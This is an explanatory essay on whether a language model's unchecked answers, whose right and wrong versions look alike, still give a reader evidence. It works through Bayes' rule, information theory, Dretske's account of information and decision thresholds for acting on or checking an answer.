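# Whether AI answers carry information when right and wrong ones look alike

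## The argument that an unverifiable answer tells the reader nothing

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, can give wrong answers that sound as fluent and confident as right ones. Some people conclude that readers learn nothing from an answer unless they can already check it.

Suppose a woman who does not program wants a copy of a Python list of names, so that she can edit the copy and leave the original alone. She asks a model twice. The first reply uses `b = a` and the second uses `b = a.copy()`, each with a short explanation in the same helpful tone. The first is wrong because `b = a` only gives the list a second name, so whatever she deletes from `b` also disappears from `a`. Anyone who has written Python for a few weeks would see the error. She does not, and if she had asked only once, she would have had no reason to suspect one. A current model is unlikely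 to get a question this easy wrong, but harder questions put her in the same position.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots each gave a different title and year (2002, 2005 and 2007), all of them wrong. A reader who compared the three answers could work out that at least two were wrong, but someone who saw only one could not tell that it was wrong.

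A language model is a program trained on text that produces an answer word by word. It first learns to approximate the patterns in a very large body of writing, and its developers then refine it, often to reduce falsehoods. The model learns grammar, tone and layout thoroughly because they follow regular patterns. People's birthdays follow no such pattern, and when the training text doesn't settle one, the model may still answer with a correctly formatted date. Kalai and colleagues add that most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which favours models that guess.

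The *form* of an answer is what a reader can see without knowing the subject: its fluency, structure, tone, length and apparent detail. Its *content* is what it claims. The two Python replies have the same form but different content. A *check* is any procedure that separates right answers from wrong ones better than reading does, such as running a test, doing a calculation or looking up a source. A check need not be perfect or take much expertise. The woman with the list, for example, could run `b = a`, delete a name from `b` and look at `a`. An *unchecked answer* is one the reader has read but not checked. The *base rate of correctness* is the share of a source's answers to a given kind of question that are correct. It depends on the kind of question, since a model that is right about nearly every beginner's Python question may be wrong about most computer scientists' birthdays.

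### Where the argument comes from

The argument reached a wide public in December 2022, when Stack Overflow, a website where programmers earn points by answering one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT. The ban came within a week of ChatGPT's public release. Willison (2022) quoted the site's reasons on 6 December. The answers were often wrong, but they typically looked as if they might be good. They were also so easy to produce that people with neither the expertise nor the willingness to check them were posting them by the thousand. Someone with at least some knowledge of the subject often had to read an answer in detail to find out that it was bad, and the volunteers who maintained quality could not keep up.

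A person who asks one question and gets one answer doesn't face the site's flood of answers, but almost any reader faces its other problems: some answers are wrong, the wrong ones look fine, and it takes knowledge to tell them from the right ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made this point about readers in an essay published the same month in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech intended to persuade without regard for the truth, and applied it to ChatGPT because developers train such models to produce plausible text rather than true statements. When they asked it basic questions about information security, most of the answers sounded plausible but were worthless. The danger, they wrote, is that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer".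 They did not expect progress to remove this danger, because the models were getting better at sounding convincing just as quickly, and they suspected that even experts were finding mistakes harder to spot. Readers had long used the look of a legal document or an academic paper as a rough sign of whether to trust it, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought they no longer could.

The rest of the essay is less sweeping than that sentence. It sets aside three kinds of task for which a model is useful all the same:

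- Tasks where the user can easily check the result. Their example is debugging, because once someone has pointed out a bug it is generally easy to confirm. They were more hesitant about new code. A user can verify it in theory, but they were not sure that this would be faster than writing it by hand, and they cited a finding that Copilot, an early coding assistant, produced insecure code 40 percent of the time.
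- Tasks where truth does not matter, such as writing fiction or jokes.
- Tasks for which part of the training text acts as a source of truth. Translation is the main case: the web holds many pages in several languages, and a model can presumably work out which ones correspond although nobody has labelled them.

They also mentioned a hopeful sign. When researchers had a model evaluate its own proposed answers, it did far better than chance.

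Both texts describe the ChatGPT of late 2022, and programmers have since come to ask few questions on Stack Overflow. Using the site's public database, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that the number of new questions fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 969 in September 2026. The decline had begun long before ChatGPT, from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014.

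It is uncertain whether the ban still stands in late 2026. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* described it as still in place, but the article must be much older than September 2026, because it reports 1,200 questions a day and the site received fewer than that in the whole of that month. On 29 October 2026, the company defended itself against talk of its demise. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it neither repeats nor withdraws the ban, but it does say that developers now visit the site to verify AI-generated answers.

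The worry behind the ban seems to have outlasted the flood, since the company has built two systems that check answers before people rely on them. In the trial that DevClass reported, a few smaller sites in the same network hid machine-written answers until users with enough reputation had verified and edited them. In June Stack Overflow (2026) announced a separate exchange for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent searches the exchange for a known solution. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, which it is instructed to show to a human before publishing. Agents and developers who later attempt the same problem report back.

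*Through a Panel Darkly*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, presents a more radical version of the argument. The writer had looked up how much energy it takes to make a solar panel and landed on the website of a firm called Sol Voltaics. The staff portraits looked computer-generated, the address led to a small strip mall with a tattoo parlour and a ballet studio, and the products were links to other companies' shops. The writer concluded that someone had probably used AI to produce the site to attract search traffic, but still gave the energy figure about 60 percent credence.

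One commenter thought this far too generous. Given where the page had probably come from, the commenter wrote, "reading it should produce no update" about the energy cost. An update, in the forum's vocabulary, is a change in how probable one takes something to be. The commenter's ground was that models are much more likely to generate false facts than true ones, to which another answered that the true fact may still be likelier than any single false one. (A further commenter reported that archived copies suggested much of the page was older than ChatGPT, in which case its unreliable author may have been a person.)

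The dispute came back in 2026 over a much better piece of writing. *Solar Storms* (croissanthology, 2026) explained how a large solar storm could destroy the transformers that electric grids depend on, and what protecting them would cost. At the end, the pseudonymous author thanked Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 for much of the research, though the prose was almost entirely human. Commenters soon found mistakes. An AI-made diagram placed electric currents in the wrong parts of the upper atmosphere, and a passage on emergency planning confused America's 3,000 utilities with its handful of grid operators. A plasma physicist who had sent the post to a specialist in space physics reported that the plasma physics was mostly wrong.

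One commenter under *Solar Storms* saw no reason to trust the parts of the post that were hard to check, since amateurs had found serious misstatements in the parts that were easiest to check. The commenter called the post "worthless to me" except perhaps as a collection of links. Another participant doubted that anyone could sincerely read the post that way and suggested bets on its accuracy. The author stood by the central claim but regretted not having consulted experts before publishing.

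### The argument in steps

These writers mostly state the conclusion together with one or two of the reasons for it. Spelled out in full, the reasoning runs:

1. Right and wrong answers from the model share the same form.
2. This reader can judge only the form of an answer.
3. An observation that is equally probable whether a claim is true or false does not change the probability of the claim.
4. So reading the answer leaves the probability that it is correct at the base rate.
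5. So the answer tells the reader nothing about the question.

Step 1 is a claim about models, and it requires only that polish be as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Step 2 is a claim about a particular reader, so the argument applies only to someone who can judge nothing but an answer's form. A Python programmer who looks at `b = a` can judge more than that, and so can anyone who has run the line. One reader might therefore learn a great deal from the same reply that gives another no information.

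Step 3 comes from probability theory, and counting shows why it holds. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and nine in ten answers are polished whether they are right or wrong. Then 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones are polished. A reader who sees a polished answer has an 80 percent chance (72 of 90) that it is right, the same as before she read it. If a smaller share of the wrong answers were polished, seeing polish would raise that chance.

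Step 4 applies this to the reader. She can observe only the answer's form, which is equally probable whether the answer is right or wrong, so observing it leaves the probability that the answer is right at the base rate. The steps don't specify that rate, which could be 30 percent or 95 percent. Stack Overflow's complaint in 2022 rested partly on a high rate of error, but the numbered argument does not, so it still applied after models improved. It also makes no assumption about whether the reader knows the base rate, and she may well not know it.

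Step 5 moves from the probability that a given reply is correct, which is the topic of step 4, to what the reader has learned about the reply's subject, such as copying lists in Python or the energy needed to make a solar panel. Anyone who tells a reader to make "no update" is asserting step 5.

### Two weaker conclusions

People who talk as if they accept step 5 often mean something more modest, such as that an unchecked answer is not worth acting on. Whether it is worth acting on depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked in *AI Snake Oil* that even a 10 percent failure rate is too high for many applications. An answer with that failure rate is still right nine times in ten. *Through a Panel Darkly* gives 60 percent credence to the energy figure, but says its author would not base important policy decisions on it as Secretary of Energy. The woman with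 the Python list might try either line on a list of party guests but refuse to try it on her only record of her customers.

The other modest claim is that believing an unchecked answer is not knowledge. Suppose she happens to receive `b = a.copy()` and believes it. Her belief is true, but she would have believed `b = a` just as readily, and many philosophers would say that someone who is right by this kind of luck does not know. This objection is about how she formed the belief, so it could hold even if the answer had made the truth much more probable for her.

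If step 5 is true, both modest claims follow in the cases at issue, because an answer that tells the reader nothing gives her no reason to act on it and no basis for knowledge. But the modest claims do not imply step 5. A reader can believe that an answer has made one line of code clearly the most likely to work, decline to run it on the customer list, and deny that she knows it will work, without contradicting herself.

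In practice, people mix these claims. Under *Solar Storms*, one commenter wrote that they usually make no update at all on learning that a model did substantial research or writing for a post. They explained that parts of such a post are likely right, but that working out which parts takes a great deal of effort and is usually not worth it. That is a reason to stop reading, but it leaves open whether the post gave the commenter any information.

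## How much an unchecked answer changes what a reader should believe

Step 4 of the argument is about whether a reply is correct, and step 5 is about the world. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because a reader can learn something about the world from a reply without learning anything about whether the reply is correct. Suppose a model names somebody as the inventor of plastic. Its reply is correct if and only if that person invented plastic, so after reading it she should be equally confident of both. Before reading it she wasn't, so her confidence that this person invented plastic should change even if her confidence that the model answered correctly stays the same.

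Suppose a reader knows that the model gets one in five questions of this kind right. She has a list of 81 possible inventors of plastic and no reason to favour any of them. Before she asks, she gives the model's reply a 20 percent chance of being correct, and she gives Leo Baekeland, who is on the list, a 1 in 81 chance, or about 1.2 percent. The model then names Baekeland. Nothing in the reply's tone or layout helps her judge it, so she still gives it a 20 percent chance of being correct, as step 4 requires. But the reply is now correct if and only if Baekeland invented plastic, so his probability must rise from 1.2 percent to 20 percent.

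The figures come from the dispute over the solar-panel website, where one of the commenters who objected to "no update" imagined a model completing a sentence about who invented plastic. The model picks the right name 20 percent of the time and each of 80 wrong names 1 percent of the time. It is wrong four times out of five, but it is 20 times as likely to produce the right name as any particular wrong one. The commenter suspected that the disagreement was partly about words.

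### Bayes' rule in odds form

The general rule for changes of this sort is Bayes' theorem, and the version that suits the problem best uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability of being true divided by its probability of being false, so a horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, a person who learns something new should multiply the old odds by a single number:

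odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds, which is step 3 of the argument.

The encyclopedia's example is a person drawn at random from the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died during the year, so the person's chance of having died is 0.9 percent. Learning that the person was at least 75 raises that chance to 8.2 percent. Of those who died, 57 percent were that old, compared with 5.6 percent of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. The person still very probably survived, even though their age is strong evidence that they died.

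The same calculation applies to Baekeland. The model names him 20 percent of the time if he is the inventor and 1 percent of the time if somebody else is, so the likelihood ratio is 20. An answer naming him raises his odds from 1:80 to 20:80, a probability of 20 percent.

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out that people use "confirm" to mean either making a claim probable or making it more probable than it was. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, thinks writers on information have kept confusing the two. The reply about Baekeland makes its claim more probable than it was, but not probable. Anyone who argues that models' answers should change nobody's mind because models mostly produce falsehoods has confused the two meanings. They have shown that the claim is still improbable, but they conclude that its probability hasn't changed.

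Step 4 holds only for a reader who has no opinion on the subject. If she has one, her final probability may differ from the model's base rate of correctness. Suppose she is 90 percent sure the answer to a yes/no question is no, and a model that is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the truth, answers yes. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so her odds on yes rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. The answer has roughly tripled the probability she gives to yes, but she should still think the model is probably wrong. Her probability that this particular answer is correct has dropped from 80 percent to 31 because it conflicts with something she already had reason to believe.

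### Measuring the change in bits

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A choice among 81 equally likely names has 6.34 bits of uncertainty, the base-2 logarithm of 81. The information in an observation is the average amount by which it reduces this uncertainty. The model's reply about the inventor reduces it to 5.78 bits, so the reader gains 0.56 of the 6.34 bits she needed.

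A measure that Scarantino adopts for single signals helps explain the 0.56. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a signal changes a probability. The model names the true inventor one time in five, which raises that inventor's probability about sixteenfold, from 1.2 percent to 20 percent, a gain of 4.02 bits. The other four times, it names somebody else, and the true inventor's probability falls from 1.2 percent to 1 percent, a loss of 0.30 bits. Weighting the gain by one fifth and the loss by four fifths gives an average gain of 0.56 bits.

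The table below compares this case with others. It assumes that the reader initially considers every candidate answer equally likely, and that when the model is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers.

| Question | Model is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the answer given, before and after | Bits gained, out of bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 1 | 50% → 50% | 0 of 1 |
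| Yes or no | 80% | 4 | 50% → 80% | 0.28 of 1 |
| 81 names | 1.2% | 1 | 1.2% → 1.2% | 0 of 6.34 |
| 81 names | 20% | 20 | 1.2% → 20% | 0.56 of 6.34 |
| 81 names | 80% | 320 | 1.2% → 80% | 4.35 of 6.34 |

A model that is right half the time on yes/no questions does no better than guessing. But a model that picks the right name out of 81 a fifth of the time does far better than guessing, and its answers carry twice as many bits as yes/no answers that are 80 percent accurate. Most questions people ask a model are open-ended. The woman who wanted to copy a Python list could not have written down a single candidate answer, so almost any line of code in the reply had a prior probability close to zero.

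### When an answer carries no information

Step 5 is true if and only if the model's answers are statistically independent of the truth, given what the reader already knows. Independence means that each possible reply is equally probable whichever candidate is true. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reply carries zero bits of information. If any reply is more probable under one candidate than under another, a reader who receives it should change her beliefs a little.

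How often a model is right does not by itself determine how much its answer should change what a reader believes. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, distinguishes how often two things occur together from whether one makes the other more probable. If something is true 70 percent of the time whether or not a sign is present, the sign is no evidence for it. Similarly, if 80 percent of the files in a folder are safe to delete and a model answers yes whenever someone asks whether one is, the model is right 80 percent of the time, but its answers are useless to a reader who already knows that proportion. Conversely, if a model gets yes/no questions wrong 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true, each answer carries 0.28 bits for a reader who knows this and reverses it.

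Whether an unchecked answer should change what a reader believes also depends on what she already knows. If she has just read a web page and the model merely repeats it, the answer gives her no new information.

Some real answers are probably almost independent of the truth. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If a model picks such dates only because they look like dates, it would pick them just as often whatever the true birthday was, and it would be right about once in 365 attempts.

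Code for copying a Python list is different. Programmers have written a lot about it, and many of them ran the lines they wrote about. If Python's designers had called the method `duplicate` instead of `copy`, manuals and forum posts would use `duplicate`, and a model trained on them would very likely use it too. The model's answer therefore depends on the truth through that text. According to the first four steps, right and wrong answers look alike, but that can be so however much a model's answers depend on the truth.

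### Harder cases

Most readers do not know how often a model is right, which is a reason to be cautious about its answer but not to ignore it. A reader can average over the possible accuracy rates, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a model is right about 95 percent of yes/no questions of some kind and that it is guessing. Half of 95 plus half of 50 is 72.5, so if she started at 50 percent, her confidence in the model's answer should rise to 72.5 percent. She gains 0.15 bits of information, about half of what she would get from a model she knew was right 80 percent of the time.

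The answer would leave her belief unchanged only if her average were exactly 50 percent, which would require her to take the possibility that the model is systematically wrong as seriously as the possibility that it is systematically right. A reader who says she has no idea, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, ends up at 50 percent on a yes/no question. But on the question with 81 names, the same attitude would raise the probability of Baekeland from 1.2 percent to 50 percent, so it is a fairly definite opinion about the model. Some philosophers would let her keep a range of rates instead of an average. If she had no prior view and is sure only that the model is right at least 60 percent of the time, she can still conclude that its answer is at least 60 percent likely to be true.

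A reader is worse off with an accuracy rate that doesn't apply to her questions than with no rate at all. In Stegmann's example, footprints that are a very good sign of quail in one forest are a much weaker sign in a forest that also has many pheasants, whose footprints look the same. Something similar can happen with a model. Suppose nine in ten of the yes/no questions people ask it are routine, and it gets 98 percent of these right but guesses on the rest, which are obscure. Overall, it is right about 93 percent of the time. But a reader may ask a model only when she has failed to find the answer elsewhere, and then most of her questions may be obscure.

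For such a reader, step 5 is true. If she relies on the 93 percent, she would do better not to ask. The model guesses right half the time, and she then raises the probability of the truth from 50 percent to 93, a gain of 0.90 bits. When it guesses wrong, she lowers that probability to 7 percent, a loss of 2.84 bits. On average she loses 0.97 bits, nearly the 1 bit that a perfect source would have given her. This seems to me the best case for the argument, though it needs guessing as well as clustering. On an obscure question with 81 candidates, a model that was right only a fifth of the time would still give 0.56 bits to a reader who used the right rate.

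A question can also have a false premise. Bayes' rule only moves probability around among the possibilities that a reader has thought of, and the truth may not be among them. Suppose the woman with the Python list later keeps lists inside her list, and asks which option makes `a.copy()` copy those as well. The model suggests `a.copy(deep=True)`. There is no such option, because the `copy` method of a Python list takes none. (A method of the same name in pandas, a popular library for handling tables, does have that option, so the reply might look right even to someone who half remembered it.)

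If a model always supplies what the question asks for, its reply is no evidence that the thing exists. Suppose the reader in the earlier example thinks there is a 50 percent chance that plastic had no single inventor, and that the model would pick one of the 81 names at random if there was none. When the model names Baekeland, the chance that there was no single inventor stays at 50 percent, and the chance that he was the inventor rises only from 0.6 percent to 10 percent. A model that sometimes objects is more useful. If it objects to 70 percent of false premises and 2 percent of sound ones, a reply without an objection is a little over three times as likely when the premise is sound as when it is false, so it is evidence for the premise.

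Long answers are seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36 percent. A reader should expect about one mistake in the answer, but she can still believe any given claim in it.

In practice the claims are not independent, and one mistake is evidence of others. The commenter who called the post on solar storms worthless reasoned this way. The strength of that evidence depends on the error rates. Suppose a reader thinks a post is equally likely to be careful, with 95 percent of its claims true, or careless, with 60 percent true. She checks one claim at random and finds it false, which is eight times as probable if the post is careless. The chance that any other claim is true drops from 78 percent to 64 percent, and a second error lowers it to just over 60 percent. She has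 good reason to trust the post less, but 60 percent is still high for a specific claim she would otherwise have thought very unlikely. The post is worthless as evidence only if careless writers do no better than she could by guessing.

### Dretske's stricter notion of information

Step 5 comes closer to being true under a stricter idea of information, which the American philosopher Fred Dretske developed in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske explained knowledge as belief caused by information. He borrowed from Shannon's theory, but it uses averages, and he wanted to say what a particular signal carries. He remarked that one cannot average the news of a grandmother's stroke with the news of a daughter's wedding.

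*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines information in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that something is so if and only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. The information a signal carries can therefore depend on the receiver's background knowledge. Suppose a chess player knows that her opponent's own pieces occupy all but two of the squares his knight could have moved to. If she then learns that the knight is not on one of those two, she gets the information that it is on the other.

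On this definition, an answer from a model that is right 80 percent of the time, or even 99 percent, never carries the information that something is true, including when the answer is correct. For example, the reply `b = a.copy()` would not carry the information that this line copies the list.

Dretske had three reasons for insisting on certainty:

- With a threshold of, say, 90 percent, a signal could carry the information that one thing is so (at 91 percent) and the information that another is so (also at 91 percent) without carrying the information that both are.
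- Information should survive perfect copying. If one signal carries the information that a second occurred, and the second carries the information that some event took place, then the first should carry the information about the event too. He called this the xerox principle. With a threshold below certainty it fails, because small doubts add up along the chain.
- No lower threshold keeps the link between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from the contents of the bag that it is red. Dretske saw no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

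Dretske also held that information has to be true, and that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) recounts that Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, by contrast, counted a false sentence as highly informative if it said a great deal. Luciano Floridi agrees with Dretske that information must be true, but separates it from informativeness. In the encyclopedia's example, a caterer has to feed exactly 200 people, and the false statement that 201 will come is more informative than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will. A model's figure for the energy that goes into a solar panel could likewise be slightly wrong and still useful.

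The usual complaint about Dretske's definition is that hardly anything satisfies it. In *Probability and information*, a commentary in the same journal issue as Dretske's summary, Suppes gives the example of a lawyer on holiday. The lawyer's office does not know where he is, but it has information that he was due to fly to New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow. From this, a client can conclude that he is almost certainly on the East Coast. Similarly, Geiger counters miss some particles and sometimes click when no particle is there, but Suppes thought it absurd to say that physics experiments with them convey no information.

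Suppes was not troubled by the first two of Dretske's reasons either. He wrote that people should be less sure of several things together than of each one separately, which is a familiar fact about probability. He also accepted that copying introduces errors, so information decays as it passes from one source to the next, but people expect this and allow for it. Both points apply to language models. A long answer is less likely to be right throughout than any one sentence in it, and a model's account of what a forum post said about a manual is less reliable than the manual.

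Scarantino calls the same complaint the Stringency Problem. A vervet monkey's alarm call does not make it certain that an eagle is near, and a frown does not make it certain that a man is angry, but biologists and psychologists say that these signals carry information. Scarantino proposes instead that a signal carries information about something whenever it changes the probability of that thing, relative to some background data. He accepts that someone who receives information in this sense does not necessarily come to know anything. Another standard criticism is that Dretske's account is circular, since he explains knowledge by information and then defines information partly by what the receiver knows. Dretske replied that repeated use of the definition would eventually remove the prior knowledge, but Scarantino has found no detailed account of how.

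Dretske knew that his requirement might seem to rule out almost all information. He answered that people always hold some things fixed when they ask what information a signal carries. A voltmeter's spring could in principle turn as soft as putty, but nobody considers this when taking a reading, just as dust in a refrigerator doesn't stop anyone from calling it empty. He called these fixed circumstances channel conditions, and he admitted that choosing them is partly pragmatic.

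A defender of language models could perhaps ignore the possibility of errors on easy questions if such errors were rare and strange enough. But Dretske also held that nobody can see that Jimmy has come home if the boy at the door might be his twin brother Johnny. This is so even if Johnny hardly ever comes home that early, as long as it remains a relevant possibility that he has. When people have already caught a model making mistakes on similar questions, its answers seem more like the sight of the boy at the door than like the reading on a voltmeter.

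Even if Dretske is right about the word "information", and an unchecked answer from such a model does not carry the information that what it says is true, it does not follow that a reader should leave her beliefs unchanged. Scarantino notes that Dretske's book discusses a signal that gives one of four possible states a probability of 0.8, and says that it carries the information that the source is *probably* in that state. Similarly, a person who has not seen the ball from the bag cannot know that it is red, but she would be wrong to think it just as likely to be white, and she would lose money if she bet that way.

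## When an unchecked answer is worth having

An answer can change how likely a reader should think something is and still be useless to her. Suppose a cook is 95 percent sure that a bottled sauce contains no nuts. She asks a model that gets 80 percent of such questions right, whether or not nuts are present, and it replies that the sauce does contain nuts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of nuts rises from 5 percent to 17 percent.

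If her guest merely dislikes nuts, she will serve the sauce at a 17 percent chance of nuts, as she would have at 5 percent. If nuts could kill her guest, she would have left the sauce out at 5 percent, and even at the roughly 1 percent that would have remained if the model's answer had been that there were no nuts. Asking the model gives her an average of 0.06 bits of information in both cases, but it could change what she does only for a guest somewhere in between, perhaps one who gets a mild rash.

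### How decision theory values information

The *value of information* is how much better a person can expect to decide with a piece of information than without it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, starts from the value of having certain beliefs. Someone about to walk to the shops must decide whether to take an umbrella. Pettigrew assumes that she picks the option with the higher expected utility, which is how much she values each possible outcome, weighted by how probable she thinks it is. If her beliefs lead her to leave the umbrella at home and it rains, the value of those beliefs is the value she places on a wet walk. The value of looking at the forecast is the value of the beliefs she would have afterwards. To decide whether to look, she averages that value over all the ways the weather and the forecast could turn out, and compares the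 result with what she expects from choosing straight away.

Janina Hosiasson proved in 1931 that free evidence never lowers the average result a person can expect from her choice, though philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 paper. The average improves if the evidence might make another choice better than her original one. Otherwise the evidence is worth nothing to her, however many bits it carries.

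The theorem is less obvious than it sounds, because true evidence can mislead. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she stays in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, and she goes. If it then turns out to be windy, she gets 6 instead of 8, but if it is sunny, she gets 14 instead of 8. Averaged over all three kinds of weather, finding out whether it is raining is worth about 1.3 to her.

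Hosiasson's result assumes that what a person learns is true and that she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. A reader who asks a language model a question learns for certain only that the model gave a particular answer. If she revises her beliefs on that basis, using the right base rate of correctness, the result applies no matter how often the model is wrong. But if she treats the answer itself as known to be true, the result no longer applies, and she may do worse on average than if she had never asked.

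Information can also be valuable when it doesn't affect any decision. Pettigrew describes a second theorem, by Graham Oddie, which says that gathering evidence never makes a person's beliefs less accurate on average. Someone who is curious about who invented plastic can therefore value an answer that changes none of her plans. But most people who ask a model for code intend to use it.

### The threshold for acting

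Suppose the woman with the Python list now wants to remove duplicate entries from her only record of her customers. The model gives her a line of code for this, and if she doesn't run it, she will do the job by hand. If the code is right, it saves her work worth £10. If it is wrong, it damages the record and leaves her £90 worse off than if she had done the job by hand.

If the line has a probability *p* of being right, using it gains her 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) pounds on average. That is more than zero only if *p* is above 90 percent. The general rule is:

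act on an answer only if its probability of being right > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If the model is right 80 percent of the time, she can expect to gain £8 from right answers and lose £18 from wrong ones, so using the line unchecked costs her £10 on average. She should do the job by hand, which makes the unchecked answer worth nothing to her, even though it has raised the probability that this particular line works from almost zero to 80 percent. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, she can expect to gain £9.50 and lose £4.50, so the unchecked answer is worth £5.

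Narayanan and Kapoor thought a 10 percent failure rate was too high for many applications. It is too high whenever a mistake does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, because the expected harm then exceeds the expected benefit.

Both amounts depend on what she would do otherwise. Suppose she finds a reliable manual that would give her the right line for £2 worth of reading, £8 less than working by hand. Compared with using the manual, a right answer from the model gains her only £2 and a wrong one loses her £98, so the threshold rises from 90 percent to 98.

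### What a check adds

She can also check the line before using it. Suppose the check takes £1 worth of her time, passes every right answer, and has a *miss rate* of 10 percent, meaning it lets through one wrong answer in ten. With the model that is right 80 percent of the time, she still gains £8 from right answers but loses only £1.80 from wrong ones. The answer was worth nothing to her unchecked, but with the check she comes out £5.20 ahead on average, after subtracting the £1 for her time.

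If the miss rate is 40 percent, she loses £7.20 from wrong answers and spends £1 on the check. That leaves her 20 pence worse off than working by hand, so she shouldn't run the check. If somebody else had already run it, she should use a line that passed, because the line would have a 91 percent chance of being right, just over her threshold. With a miss rate above 44 percent, a line that passed would fall below her 90 percent threshold, and the check would be useless even if it were free.

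The table shows her average result in pounds for models of different accuracy, counting the £1 for the check and treating work by hand as zero.

| Model is right | Unchecked | Check that misses 10% | Check that misses 40% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −40.00 | −0.50 | −14.00 | Work by hand |
| 80% | −10.00 | 5.20 | −0.20 | Better check |
| 95% | 5.00 | 8.05 | 6.70 | Better check |
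| 99% | 9.00 | 8.81 | 8.54 | Use it unchecked |

An answer can be worth using unchecked and still be worth checking. At 95 percent, the better check adds £3.05 to the £5 she could expect without it. Even the weaker check is worth doing at 95 percent, though it wasn't at 80. At 80 percent she wouldn't use the line unchecked, and the weaker check barely made it good enough to use. She would use the line anyway at 95 percent, so the check only has to catch enough mistakes to cover its cost.

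With the better check, she should work by hand if the model is right less than about 53 percent of the time, and use the line unchecked if it is right more than about 98.8 percent of the time. In between, she should check. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two similar thresholds for doctors, based on the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test first in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

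The wide middle range helps a reader who is unsure of the base rate. If she knows only that the model is right between 80 and 95 percent of the time, using the line unchecked could be worth from −£10 to £5, so she can't tell whether to do it. Checking the line first is worth between £5.20 and £8.05, which makes it the better choice at any rate in that range. She still needs a fair idea of the miss rate. The miss rates used here are invented, but researchers have measured some in experiments with readers and programmers.

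### The same answer for different readers

An answer's value depends on the reader and the stakes as much as on the model. If the woman uses the same line on a list of party guests, where a mistake would cost her £1, the threshold is 9 percent, and an unchecked answer from the 80 percent model is worth £7.80. A programmer who was about to type that line anyway gains nothing from the model's suggestion.

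She can also reduce the loss from a wrong line. Suppose she first spends £1 worth of time copying the customer file. A wrong line then costs her only £2, for the trouble of noticing the damage and restoring the file. She can expect to come out £6.60 ahead, compared with £5.20 if she checks the line, although she knows no more than before about whether it is right. But this works only if she notices the damage while she still has the copy. If the line deletes three customers and she finds out after throwing the copy away, she is back to losing £90.

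### Where mistakes are cheap

Someone who can describe a kind of roof but doesn't know its name can ask a model for the term and type it into a search engine. If a wrong term wastes one minute and a right one saves half an hour, asking saves time on average as long as the model has more than a 1 in 31 chance of being right, or about 3 percent. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten would still be worth asking. The search also acts as a check, since a wrong term is likely to bring up pictures of the wrong roof.

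Possible explanations can be useful in the same way. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the result, he described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first was the team's own, that some of these bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. This account comes from Google DeepMind, which developed the agent, and one success doesn't show how often such lists contain the right explanation. Penadés could recognise it because he already knew it. A team that didn't would still have had to test the explanations, but it could have started with the one ranked first.

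Whether such a list is worth having depends on the cost of the tests. Suppose the right explanation is worth £100,000 to a laboratory, and there is a 50 percent chance that it is one of the five, with each equally likely. If the laboratory tests them in turn until one succeeds or the list runs out, it will need four tests on average. The list is then worth £10,000 if each test costs £10,000, and nothing if each costs more than £12,500. A model that ranked the explanations well would lower the average number of tests, so the laboratory could afford more expensive tests.

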